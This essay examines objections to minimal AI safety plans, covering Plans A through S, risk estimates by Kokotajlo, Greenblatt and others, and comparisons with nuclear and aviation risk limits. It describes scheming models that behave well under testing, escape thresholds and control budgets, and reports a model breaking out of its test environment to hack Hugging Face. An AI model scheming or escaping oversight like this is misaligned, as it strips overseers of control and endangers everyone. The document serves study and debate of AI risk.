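# The objection that minimal AI safety plans make catastrophic risk seem acceptable

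## What minimal AI safety plans are and what critics object to

A minimal AI safety plan is a published list of the least that an AI developer should do to keep control of its systems when time, money and political will are short. AI safety researchers have put out a handful of such plans since 2023, mostly as talks and forum posts for one another. These researchers think companies may build AI that outperforms people at most work within a few years, and they doubt that any government will step in, so they ask what a company in a hurry could still do. Critics, many of whom want governments to stop the development of more capable AI, object that the plans leave a large chance of catastrophe, and that when experts write such plans, they make that risk look reasonable to accept.

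### The danger the plans address

The catastrophe is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. Humans might die out, or they might survive without any say in what happens to them. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post on how AI could go wrong, defines it as "AI disempowering humans or causing mass harm to them". The post lists it separately from people using AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and from a few people taking over a democracy. Minimal plans mostly don't address those other dangers.

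An AI takeover would come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well, and a system may learn to produce whatever scores well, which is not always what the developers wanted. A capable system with an unwanted goal also has a reason to behave well during tests and act on the goal later, once it has more power. Safety researchers call this scheming. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said this is a core reason why nobody can fix alignment quickly, because some failures appear only when it is too late to correct them. The interview also covers a small real case from that month, in which an OpenAI model broke out of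 its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face.

Racing makes all of this worse. A company or country races when it develops more capable AI as fast as possible for fear that a rival will get there first. The goal is superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defined on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast as AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also faster and cheaper. Companies can use AI for AI research, so each generation may speed up the next, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky described on his blog Cold Takes how hurry alone might leave the world under the control of misaligned AI, as companies deploy systems as fast as they can.

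Two more terms recur in the plans. Lead time is the number of months by which a developer is ahead of its rivals. A company six months ahead could stop making its systems more capable for five months, put its staff and computers on safety work, and still be ahead. A handoff happens when a developer lets AI systems take over safety research and strategic decisions, including the job of building their own successors. Some plans recommend a handoff on the expectation that AI systems will work too fast for people to follow. If the systems are misaligned at that point, people may not get another chance to fix them.

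### What makes a plan minimal

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, was unusually open about the conditions his plan assumes. He imagined an AI company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do the wide range of things a person can) by 2027, and that it would carry out his plan but not accept a delay of more than three months. He made cautious assumptions about nearly everything else. The race to build AGI continues, governments sign no major treaty, and researchers make no breakthrough, so they work with somewhat better versions of the tools they already have.

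Under those conditions, Hobbhahn named two things a developer must achieve at a minimum. It must keep its most capable models safe from theft, because nobody can guarantee that a thief will apply the safety measures. It must also ensure that the first AI system to speed up research dramatically, say tenfold, is not scheming successfully, because the developer will rely on that system to make the next ones safe. Hobbhahn presented his list of measures as what developers should do "AT LEAST". He did not think it was anywhere near sufficient, and compared it to putting brakes on a car without yet considering seatbelts or airbags. He also conceded that a better version would include how much risk its author expected and how much the developer was willing to take.

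How much a minimal safety plan asks for depends on the kind of developer its author has in mind. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be scheming, sorted developers by caution. The most careful kind wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a system tries pretty hard to get around the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep real companies from holding to that standard. The next most cautious is a reasonable developer in a huge rush, followed by an unreasonable developer that is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. He also describes a developer in a war for survival that would be as willing to lose to AI as to the enemy.

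Minimal plans are for the two rushed developers. In the scenario that Shlegeris's title refers to, the company pays lip service to AI risk and only ten of its employees worry seriously about misalignment. He assumes they get perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Whatever they install has to use few resources and stay out of their colleagues' way, or the company would undo it.

### The main plans in order

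- 2023: Karnofsky, in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, picked out four kinds of useful work (alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI projects that succeed while staying careful, and information security) and thought them about as much of a plan as anyone needed for the time being.
- 2023: Shlegeris gave a talk on the alignment plan he then favoured for a company about to build transformative AI while others were close behind.
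- January 2025: Hobbhahn published his plan for a developer that will accept no more than three months' delay.
- January 2025: Shlegeris described the ten worried employees and what they could do on a tiny budget.
- 2025: Josh Clymer wrote a plan for a responsible developer, one that takes the danger seriously but still has competitors.
- 2026: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project drafted a roadmap for a leading company with up to a year's lead, as a companion to the scenario *AI 2040*.

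Developers have published similar plans. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a proposal on its Alignment Science Blog to audit a model repeatedly while building it. If staff found a warning sign, they would rewind part of the training and try again. If they kept failing, they would change plans.

Karnofsky argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field working to prevent it hardly grows, whereas Hobbhahn expects catastrophe unless developers meet his two minimum conditions.

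### Plans A, B, C, D and S

People in this debate often refer to strategies by letter. The letters come from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranked strategies by how much political will each one needs and how much time for safety work that level of political will would allow. Larsen, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and three co-authors then used the letters in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published on 9 July 2026. In it, candidates in the 2028 US presidential election argue over five options. The times in the table are Greenblatt's, except for Plan S, which was not among his plans.

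| Label | What happens | Time for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | The United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other | About ten years |
| Plan B | The United States sabotages China's programme to gain time | One to three years |
| Plan C | A leading company spends some of its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| Plan D | Companies race at full speed | Little or none |
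| Plan S | Governments shut down the development of more capable AI | Indefinite |

The meaning of "Plan D" has shifted slightly. Greenblatt used it for what a small team with limited computing power could do inside a company with hardly any interest in the problem, while *AI 2040* uses it for the race itself. Greenblatt also had a Plan E, for even less political will. Kokotajlo called Plan D the default when he spoke to Lawfare in August 2026. Minimal plans therefore belong to C and D. The roadmap and Clymer's plan are for C, the ten employees are in D, and Hobbhahn's three-month developer is near the border between them.

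Plan A is not minimal in this sense, since it needs a treaty between rivals. Larsen told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that he wanted the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The AI Futures Project subtitled its announcement post, *AI 2040* (2026), "The least bad plan we currently know of", and stresses that it is recommending Plan A, not predicting it. The team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours, which helps explain why some of its members also write plans for C and D. People who write minimal plans do not prefer them to a treaty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes praise for Plan A from both Shlegeris and Hobbhahn.

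Critics make some of the same objections to Plan A as to the minimal plans, because it ends in superintelligence and its authors do not claim that it is safe. Mowshowitz reports that they sympathise with Plan S but expect a shutdown to be unstable and hard to win support for. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the reasoning more fully in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), arguing that arms-control deals tend to break down within decades, that a cheating country could be training AI on hidden chips, and that better technology will in time let small groups build what now takes a giant data centre.

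### Five claims inside one objection

The critics do not object to planning itself. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, some of the most pessimistic of them, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pressed AI companies to choose a plan and write it down. They and others make five claims against minimal plans, any of which can be true even if the rest are false: that the residual risk is too high, that publishing the plan makes the risk seem normal, that the plan weakens campaigns for a halt, that developers use it as cover, and that the people who carry it out become complicit.

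Residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains even if a developer carries out the plan. Baseline risk is the chance of catastrophe if the plan did not exist or everyone ignored it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a plan cuts the chance from 40% to 25%. A critic who calls 25% too high may mean that nobody has the right to impose such a gamble on everyone else, or that an available alternative would leave a lower risk. People often confuse these objections, but a plan's author can accept one and reject the other. Kokotajlo does this for Plan A, which he estimates leaves roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

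Risk normalization happens when people come to accept as ordinary a level of danger they once thought intolerable. The claim that minimal plans cause it is about readers and doesn't depend on whether the plans are good. A plan could dull people's alarm even if it is accurate and estimates the risk honestly, while a poor plan could leave them as alarmed as before, or more so. A plan's author may be affected too, as Shlegeris admitted when he looked back on his 2023 talk.

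A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable AI, for years or indefinitely. The table lists one version, Plan S. A plan might weaken the campaign for a halt by taking up officials' attention or by persuading them that something less is enough. In the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, one critic said that recent political momentum favored Plan S much more than Plan A, and asked why nobody was using that momentum to push for Plan S. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, however, he says that attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

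A developer uses a respected researcher's plan as cover when it cites the plan, carries out a fraction of it and so escapes tougher demands, whatever the researcher intended. The developer's opponents can also use the plan. Hobbhahn wanted AI companies to publish detailed plans so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise them.

Data alone cannot settle whether an individual is complicit. An employee might lower the risk and still share responsibility for a project that should not exist, or might be blameless even though the safeguards failed. A reader raised the question in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, asking whether the argument implied that fewer safety staff should quit in protest.

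Defenders of minimal plans answer most of these objections by arguing that developers will go ahead whether or not anyone publishes a plan, so plans should be compared with the baseline risk, not with a world in which the race has stopped. On this view, a modest plan that a hurried company might follow would reduce the risk more than a better plan that no company will adopt.

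## Reading the risk estimates that plan authors give

A reader cannot yet compare Kokotajlo's 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A with another plan's figure, or with the baseline risk, because it is not clear what the 15% covers. Four questions settle what such a figure means:

1. Which outcome does the author have in mind: AI takeover, human extinction, or something broader?
2. Over what period?
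3. What does the author take for granted, such as a treaty or a company with a lead?
4. Does the author assume that people carry out the plan well?

None of the estimates below comes with all four answers, and a missing answer can change what a figure means several times over.

### How the answers change the number

"Catastrophe" can mean quite different futures. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction from near-extinction, in which the human population shrinks drastically for thousands of years. It also distinguishes loss of autonomy, in which AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices, from loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people fairly free in their private lives. The paper's risk estimates overlap only partly with estimates of AI takeover. They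 leave out loss of control alone, which counts as a takeover, and include a terrorist group destroying humanity with a powerful AI system, which does not.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A 15% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over three years is about 5.3% a year, but over ten years it is about 1.6% a year. Legal risk limits in other industries often apply to a single year, so an estimate can't be compared with them unless it states a period. Cappelen and his co-authors chose a few thousand years, long enough for a tiny yearly risk to add up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster within a thousand years is about 63%.

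Estimates that cover a longer period also include dangers other than AI. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that the longer the world delays advanced AI to work on alignment, the lower the risk from AI and the higher the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats. More delay eventually stops helping, though he thinks that point is decades away. An author who counts every catastrophe until 2100 will therefore give Plan A a higher risk estimate than one who counts only AI takeovers until 2040.

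Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for a leading company raises a similar problem over a shorter period. A company that follows it accepts some danger early on to leave more time to prepare for the handoff. After the handoff, its AI systems still have to build trustworthy successors while less careful rivals try to catch up. An estimate that stopped at the handoff would leave out that later danger.

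Kokotajlo's 15% risk estimate applies only if the United States and China adopt Plan A, which he thinks is unlikely. Quoting it as his estimate of the risk people actually face makes him sound far more optimistic than he is.

Adopting a plan is also different from carrying it out well. *AI 2040* depicts a good version in which, Alexander explains, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart America. The 15% seems to cover worse versions too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if governments adopt Plan A, it is most likely to fail because regulators approve an AI system they wrongly think is safe, probably early on, when they have little experience. His next biggest worry is that the deal breaks down. It is hard to see what the 15% would include if it left out both of these failures.

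It is unclear how badly people can carry out Plan A before it stops working. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten tabletop exercises (role-playing war games) that start with the United States and China agreeing in principle to something like it. These went much better on average than games without a deal, but some still ended in disaster. In roughly two of them, the players capped developers' computing power but did not find out what developers were doing with it. In the one Kokotajlo described in detail, safety research made little progress for several years, a new administration lifted the cap, and misaligned AI systems took over.

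Greenblatt, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, calls Plan A "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", but he treats verification and very strong transparency as its core. The game Kokotajlo described left out the transparency, and he guesses that full research transparency is the part of Plan A least likely to happen. So an author who estimates the risk under "something like Plan A" should say whether that plan still includes the transparency.

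### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | What the author takes for granted | Do people carry out the plan well? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo: about 15% | "Total catastrophe", undefined | Not given | The United States and China adopt Plan A | Not stated; the figure probably covers mistakes |
| The *AI 2040* authors: 5–20% | Plan A or something like it happens (not a risk) | Not given | Nothing | Does not apply |
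| Kokotajlo: more likely than not | AI systems turn on people | Not given, probably a few years | Current conditions, meaning a race | There is no plan |
| Greenblatt and Larsen: takeover is arguably the most likely outcome | Misaligned AI takes over | Not given | A responsible company leads by 1–12 months and follows the roadmap | Yes |

Kokotajlo gave the 15% while answering questions about concentration of power and social upheaval, so "total catastrophe" may well include a few people using AI to rule everyone else. He also said that different people have different answers. The 5–20% is the range of the co-authors' separate guesses, not a margin of error around a figure they agree on.

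In his statement about racing, he gave no number, but "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%. He also thinks there is an even chance that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so he probably expects the danger within years. He did not say when he would consider the danger past.

Greenblatt and Larsen's claim about their own roadmap is harder to convert into a percentage. They call takeover "arguably the most likely outcome", which could mean less than 50%. Takeover at 40% would be the most likely outcome if a good future were at 35% and some other disaster at 25%. If they had only takeover and survival in mind, the figure would be above 50%. "Arguably" also leaves room for takeover not being the most likely outcome.

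Greenblatt and Larsen's reasons are clearer than their risk estimate. The company has too little time and money for a high degree of safety, and it would sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk because it expects worse from its rivals. It also might not find out how large the risk was. They expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the roadmap recommends, so the risk is presumably higher if a company only half follows it. They describe the whole document as a very rough draft.

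Other authors are even less specific. Hobbhahn admitted that his plan lacks such a figure, and Karnofsky's "nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover could mean 10% or 60%. In such cases it helps to check what the author said later or elsewhere. The AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040* without a risk figure. Less than three weeks later, Kokotajlo gave the 15% in an interview and mentioned that the authors had each put quick guesses in one of the scenario's supplements.

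The scenario's changelog also lists corrections and updates to the supplements as late as 23 September, according to a column by the Japanese company Timewell. Anyone who quotes a number from the scenario should therefore include the date of the version.

A plan's author could avoid most of this trouble with one sentence, such as this made-up example: "If a company with a six-month lead adopts this plan and follows it about as well as it follows its current safety policy, the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 is about 35%." Readers who disagreed with the 35% would know which outcome, date and conditions it referred to.

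### Combining the estimates into a total

To get the overall risk, a reader has to weigh the risk under the plan by the chance that the plan happens, then do the same for the world without it. If *p* is the chance of Plan A, *a* the risk under Plan A and *b* the risk otherwise, then

total risk = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The following illustrative example uses the top of the co-authors' range for *p*, Kokotajlo's 15% for *a*, and 50% for *b*, the lowest value that fits "more likely than not".

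- With a 20% chance of Plan A, the total is 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 50% = 3% + 40% = 43%.
- With a 5% chance of Plan A, the total is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 50% = 0.75% + 47.5%, or about 48%.

Plan A contributes only 3 of the 43 percentage points in the more hopeful case. The other 40 come from worlds in which nobody adopts it, so the total depends mostly on the risk in those worlds. Removing all the risk from Plan A would lower the total from 43% to 40%. Cutting the risk in the other worlds from 50% to 40% would lower the total from 43% to 35%, even though those worlds would still be very dangerous.

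Raising the chance of Plan A also lowers the total risk. In this example, each additional percentage point lowers it by 0.35 points, because a 15% risk replaces a 50% risk. Raising the chance from 5% to 20% therefore lowers the total by a little over 5 points. That is a large reduction, but the total is still above 40%.

The value chosen for *b* makes far more difference, so a total quoted without it leaves out the most important assumption. If *b* is 70%, the total is 59% with a 20% chance of Plan A and 67% with a 5% chance. If *b* is 90%, the totals are 75% and 86%.

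The example also follows some of the rules above only loosely. "Total catastrophe" may include human dictators, while the 50% covers only AI systems turning on people, so adding them together probably undercounts the disasters in the world without Plan A. The 5–20% covers "something like" Plan A, which could be a weaker version than the one with a 15% risk. "Otherwise" includes Plans B, C, D and S, so the 50% has to stand for the average of all these. A reader who thinks a shutdown is fairly likely and fairly safe should use a lower number.

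### Building an estimate from separate assumptions

Another way to estimate the risk is to split it into parts. Cappelen and colleagues identify four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to be a threat (a technical plateau). Humanity might ban AI research (a cultural plateau). Powerful AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment). Or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity (oversight).

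The authors treat a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight as layers of protection, in that order, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. So they multiply the chances of each layer failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 50%, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

The table shows the risk calculation for several imaginary people with different opinions. It lists the chance each person gives to each layer, in the order technical plateau, ban, alignment, oversight. The final column gives the risk if powerful AI does arrive, which is the product of the failure chances for alignment and oversight alone.

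| Person | Chance that each layer holds | Risk of destruction | Risk if neither plateau happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The final column is the relevant one for minimal plans, because their authors assume that companies will build powerful AI and that no ban will stop them. The moderate optimist's 6.25% looks reassuring largely because it includes a 75% chance that powerful AI never arrives. If powerful AI does arrive, the same person's estimate is 25%. A reader who overlooks this difference can easily compare a general estimate of AI risk with a minimal plan's residual risk and wrongly conclude that the plan makes matters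 worse.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude from the exercise only that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must believe that alignment or oversight would then succeed more than 75% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each layer faces serious difficulties, such as the race between developers in the case of a ban, and that nobody should be as confident as the strong optimist.

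Anyone who copies the method can easily misjudge the chances, because each has to be conditional on the earlier layers having failed, and people tend to judge each layer on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment and oversight each fail half the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 25% of cases. But the AI systems with the worst goals may also be the best at hiding them, so oversight might fail in 80% of the cases where alignment has failed. Then both would fail in 40% of cases.

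Splitting up the question also does not make the inputs any better. The pessimist gives each layer one-ninth of the chance that the strong optimist gives it, which does not sound like a hopeless disagreement, and yet the pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Even somebody who puts every layer between 5% and 25% ends up with a total anywhere from about 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is about 32%.)

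### Why these figures are judgements

All of these authors are guessing, and they mostly admit it. Kokotajlo said the authors "threw out" the numbers in the supplement quickly and that nobody had proven them. No better source exists, because there are no past superintelligences to count the way an insurer counts house fires. Some forecasters instead work out how often past events that resemble a takeover in some respect led to disaster, but the answer depends heavily on which events they decide are similar enough.

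Kokotajlo's group has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, but the share that end in takeover doesn't measure the risk of takeover, because it depends on whether the person playing the AI systems chooses to make them aligned, which is what a risk estimate has to judge. Most of the games begin a few months before AI systems automate AI research, with players representing governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. They usually end with superintelligent systems that could easily take over if they wanted to. If the AI systems are misaligned, the game often ends in a takeover. Otherwise, the players move on to fighting over who controls the AI.

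The games are more useful for showing how events might unfold. In about four of them, for instance, countries agreed to shut down most AI development only after an AI system had escaped onto the internet, and the United States or China secretly kept a small project going. A planner can learn from that scenario without believing it has a 4% chance of happening.

Some of the people making these estimates have good records as forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. That is a reason to take him seriously on how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about the chance of a takeover, because nobody has been able to check a takeover forecast against what happened. Even if the world adopts Plan A and comes through safely, that will do little to show whether 15% or 50% was the better estimate, since both are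 compatible with a safe outcome.

### What the spread between authors shows

*AI 2040* is a scenario its co-authors worked on for about a year, and their estimates of whether Plan A will happen still differ by a factor of four. Estimates differ more in the wider field, where Shlegeris has spoken of a 10–20% risk and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI consider failure nearly certain.

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the figures refer to different outcomes or assume different circumstances. Kokotajlo, for example, gives one figure for a world with Plan A and another for a race. A good part of the disagreement remains after accounting for this, and it usually comes down to a few specific assumptions. Kokotajlo described one of them when discussing MIRI. He thinks that with several years and strong outside scrutiny, developers could probably build AI systems at the level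 of top human experts that honestly try to do safety research, and that these systems could then work out how to make superintelligence safe. As he understands MIRI's view, decision-makers would fail before that stage by approving AI systems that only seemed aligned. Someone who accepts that view has little use for the 15% estimate, because it assumes humanity reaches that stage.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees from the other side. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he finds the scenario so implausible that he does not know where to start. He attributes his reaction to a divide between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, do not. In the terms of *AI Survival Stories*, he disputes how powerful AI systems can become, while MIRI and Kokotajlo disagree over whether people can align them in time.

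So the spread between estimates should not be treated as an error bar. Averaging Kokotajlo's 15% with a near-certainty of failure gives about 55%, which neither side believes and which matches no particular view of how the future might go. Agreement between authors also needs some caution. Six people who wrote a scenario together have read the same material and argued with one another for months, so six similar guesses from them are much weaker evidence than six from strangers. A reader does better to find the assumption two authors disagree on, decide which of them is right about it, and redo the arithmetic.

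## Comparing those estimates with risk limits in other hazardous fields

Several regulators of nuclear power, aviation and heavy industry have published numbers for how much risk is acceptable in their fields, which can help a reader judge whether an estimate of AI risk is high. Nearly all of those numbers are far below the estimates for AI. They also come in different units, and some are targets that an operator can miss without breaking the law.

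### The limits and their units

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two numerical objectives for people who live near a nuclear power plant. Their risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. NRC analysts usually assume that accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the objective for prompt deaths is about 5 in 10 million a year.

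Nobody can measure a risk that small directly, so the NRC also uses a benchmark of no more than one core damage accident per 10,000 years of running a reactor. In such an accident, the fuel overheats and starts to melt. The United States has about 95 reactors, so the benchmark allows roughly one core damage accident a century. These accidents don't necessarily kill anyone. The one at Three Mile Island in 1979 melted much of the core but caused no immediate deaths.

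The NRC's policy statement influenced how the agency decides which upgrades to demand from existing plants, though it is not a regulation. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to an NRC staff paper (1998).

Aviation limits risk per hour of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that designers aim for less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from failures of an aircraft's systems. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects the same of any failure it classes as catastrophic, and manufacturers follow its *AC 25.1309-1B* when they calculate the average per flight hour. Because the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition separately,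 a passenger's total risk is much higher. Someone who flies 100 hours a year could face up to a 1 in 100,000 risk each year from all 100 failure conditions together.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expresses its limits as one person's yearly risk of death, which makes them the easiest to compare with other risks. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the agency makes decisions, gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. HSE regards a risk of 1 in a million a year as low enough for most people to ignore.

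Regulators usually want an accident to be rarer if it could kill more people. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at once intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. For each of its dams, the US Bureau of Reclamation multiplies the yearly chance of failure by the number of people who would die. The case for repairs becomes stronger once the result is above 0.001 deaths a year. By that guideline, a dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people should have less than a 1 in a million chance of failing each year.

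### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, HSE requires operators to stay under the risk limit and also to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a chemical plant exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, and a new valve would halve it. The risk is already well under the limit for the public, but the company must still fit the valve unless doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

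Safety engineers sort risks into three regions, as *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describes. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE first drew these regions for nuclear power. Its inspectors now also apply them to chemical plants under COMAH, the British rules on major accident hazards, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains.

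Like ALARP, minimal AI safety plans start from what a developer can manage. But ALARP applies only to risks below the limit. If a risk is above it, HSE would normally rule the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to continue. A developer that has done everything practicable under competitive pressure has still not shown that its risk is below the limit. It might not even have met the ALARP test, because HSE does not accept a company's finances as a reason to leave out a measure, and "our rivals would overtake us" is a similar excuse.

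### Converting 15% into the same units

Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A, spread evenly over an assumed ten years, is about 1.6% a year, the value of *r* that satisfies

(1 − *r*)^10 = 0.85

The 1.6% estimate is about 160 times HSE's limit for the public, which is 0.01% a year. The table compares the estimate with the other limits.

| What the limit covers | Limit per year | 1.6% a year is higher by a factor of |
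| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of a worker, UK | 1 in 1,000 | 16 |
| Accident killing 50 or more people, UK | 1 in 5,000 | 80 |
| Death of a member of the public, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 160 |
| Core damage in one reactor, US | 1 in 10,000 | 160 |
| Death from system failures for a passenger who flies 100 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 1,600 |
| Prompt death of a reactor's neighbour, US | 5 in 10 million | 32,000 |

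Changing the period changes these factors a great deal, but the risk remains well above HSE's limit for the public. A 15% risk is about 530 times the limit if spread over three years and 16 times the limit if spread over a century. If Kokotajlo is ten times too pessimistic and the true risk is 1.5% over ten years, it is still about 15 times the limit.

An estimate by Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, is easier to convert to an annual risk because it gives an outcome and a period. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (September 2026) reports that he said there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade. That is more than 1% a year, over 100 times HSE's limit. Hubinger was describing the risk he thinks people actually face, while Kokotajlo's 15% assumes a treaty.

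To stay within a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for ten years, a plan would have to keep total risk to about 0.1%. If alignment and oversight were the only protections and failed independently, each would have to work about 97% of the time. None of the minimal plans claims reliability close to that.

### What the conversion hides

The limits mostly concern death, but an AI takeover could leave people alive, and no safety regulator has a limit for the survivors' loss of control. If half of all takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, a 15% risk of takeover over ten years would mean a yearly risk of death of about 0.8%, roughly 80 times HSE's limit for the public.

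In other ways the comparison makes AI risk look too acceptable. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to the people most exposed to a hazard, such as those living beside a plant. If one technology exposed everyone in the world to that risk, about 800,000 people would die in an average year, and no regulator would license it. Extinction would also kill everyone at once and prevent future generations. The rule that bigger accidents must be rarer suggests a much stricter limit, though regulators never intended it for anything so large. HSE's figure for accidents that kill 50 people allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year. At 8 billion deaths, the same average would allow one accident every 800 billion years. That isn't a usable standard, but it shows that the factor of 160 could be far too low if takeover means extinction.

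Risk can also be much higher for a short time without changing the yearly average much. NRC staff raised this problem in 1998, when they suggested a separate goal for temporary conditions at a reactor, such as maintenance stages when operators lower the cooling water level. A handoff to AI systems might be similar. If most of a plan's 15% risk came within a few months, the average of 1.6% a year would be correct but would understate the danger during those months.

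The numbers also rest on very different evidence. Engineers estimate the probability of core damage from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and can check parts of the calculation against past accidents. The AI estimates are guesses, and the people who made them say so. Whether this difference matters depends on how a regulator treats ignorance. Not knowing how likely an accident is can be a reason to reject an estimate, but regulators do not usually treat it as a reason to approve a reactor.

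### Compton's limit for the Trinity test

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, seems to offer a closer precedent. Before the test in July 1945, some physicists in the US Manhattan Project worried that the bomb's heat might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the sea and destroy the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, supposedly set the highest chance of this that he would accept. Writers on AI often cite his limit but disagree about what it was.

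Most versions of the story go back to an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes the same interview, but says the project was to proceed only if the chance was below three in a million, which is nine times as high. One of these figures is probably a garbled copy of the other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on controlling advanced AI, calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times higher again.

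Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, told Horgan that he had been completely certain and that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire?* reports that in 1975 he denied there had ever been even the one-in-three-million chance. Enrico Fermi thought ignition was unlikely but worried about undiscovered effects at such extreme temperatures, according to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, as quoted in a leaflet by the anti-nuclear campaigners Salisbury CND (2025).

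Compton's 1956 memoir predates the Buck interview, and the lines usually quoted from it contain no number. He recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. According to Ord, he held that the bombs should never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. So a writer can fairly cite Compton for the principle that a project should stop unless its builders can rule out the end of the world, but a writer who cites him for a figure should say which version it is. A 15% risk is 5,000 times the highest of the three figures and 450,000 times the lowest.

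### Tegmark's Compton constant

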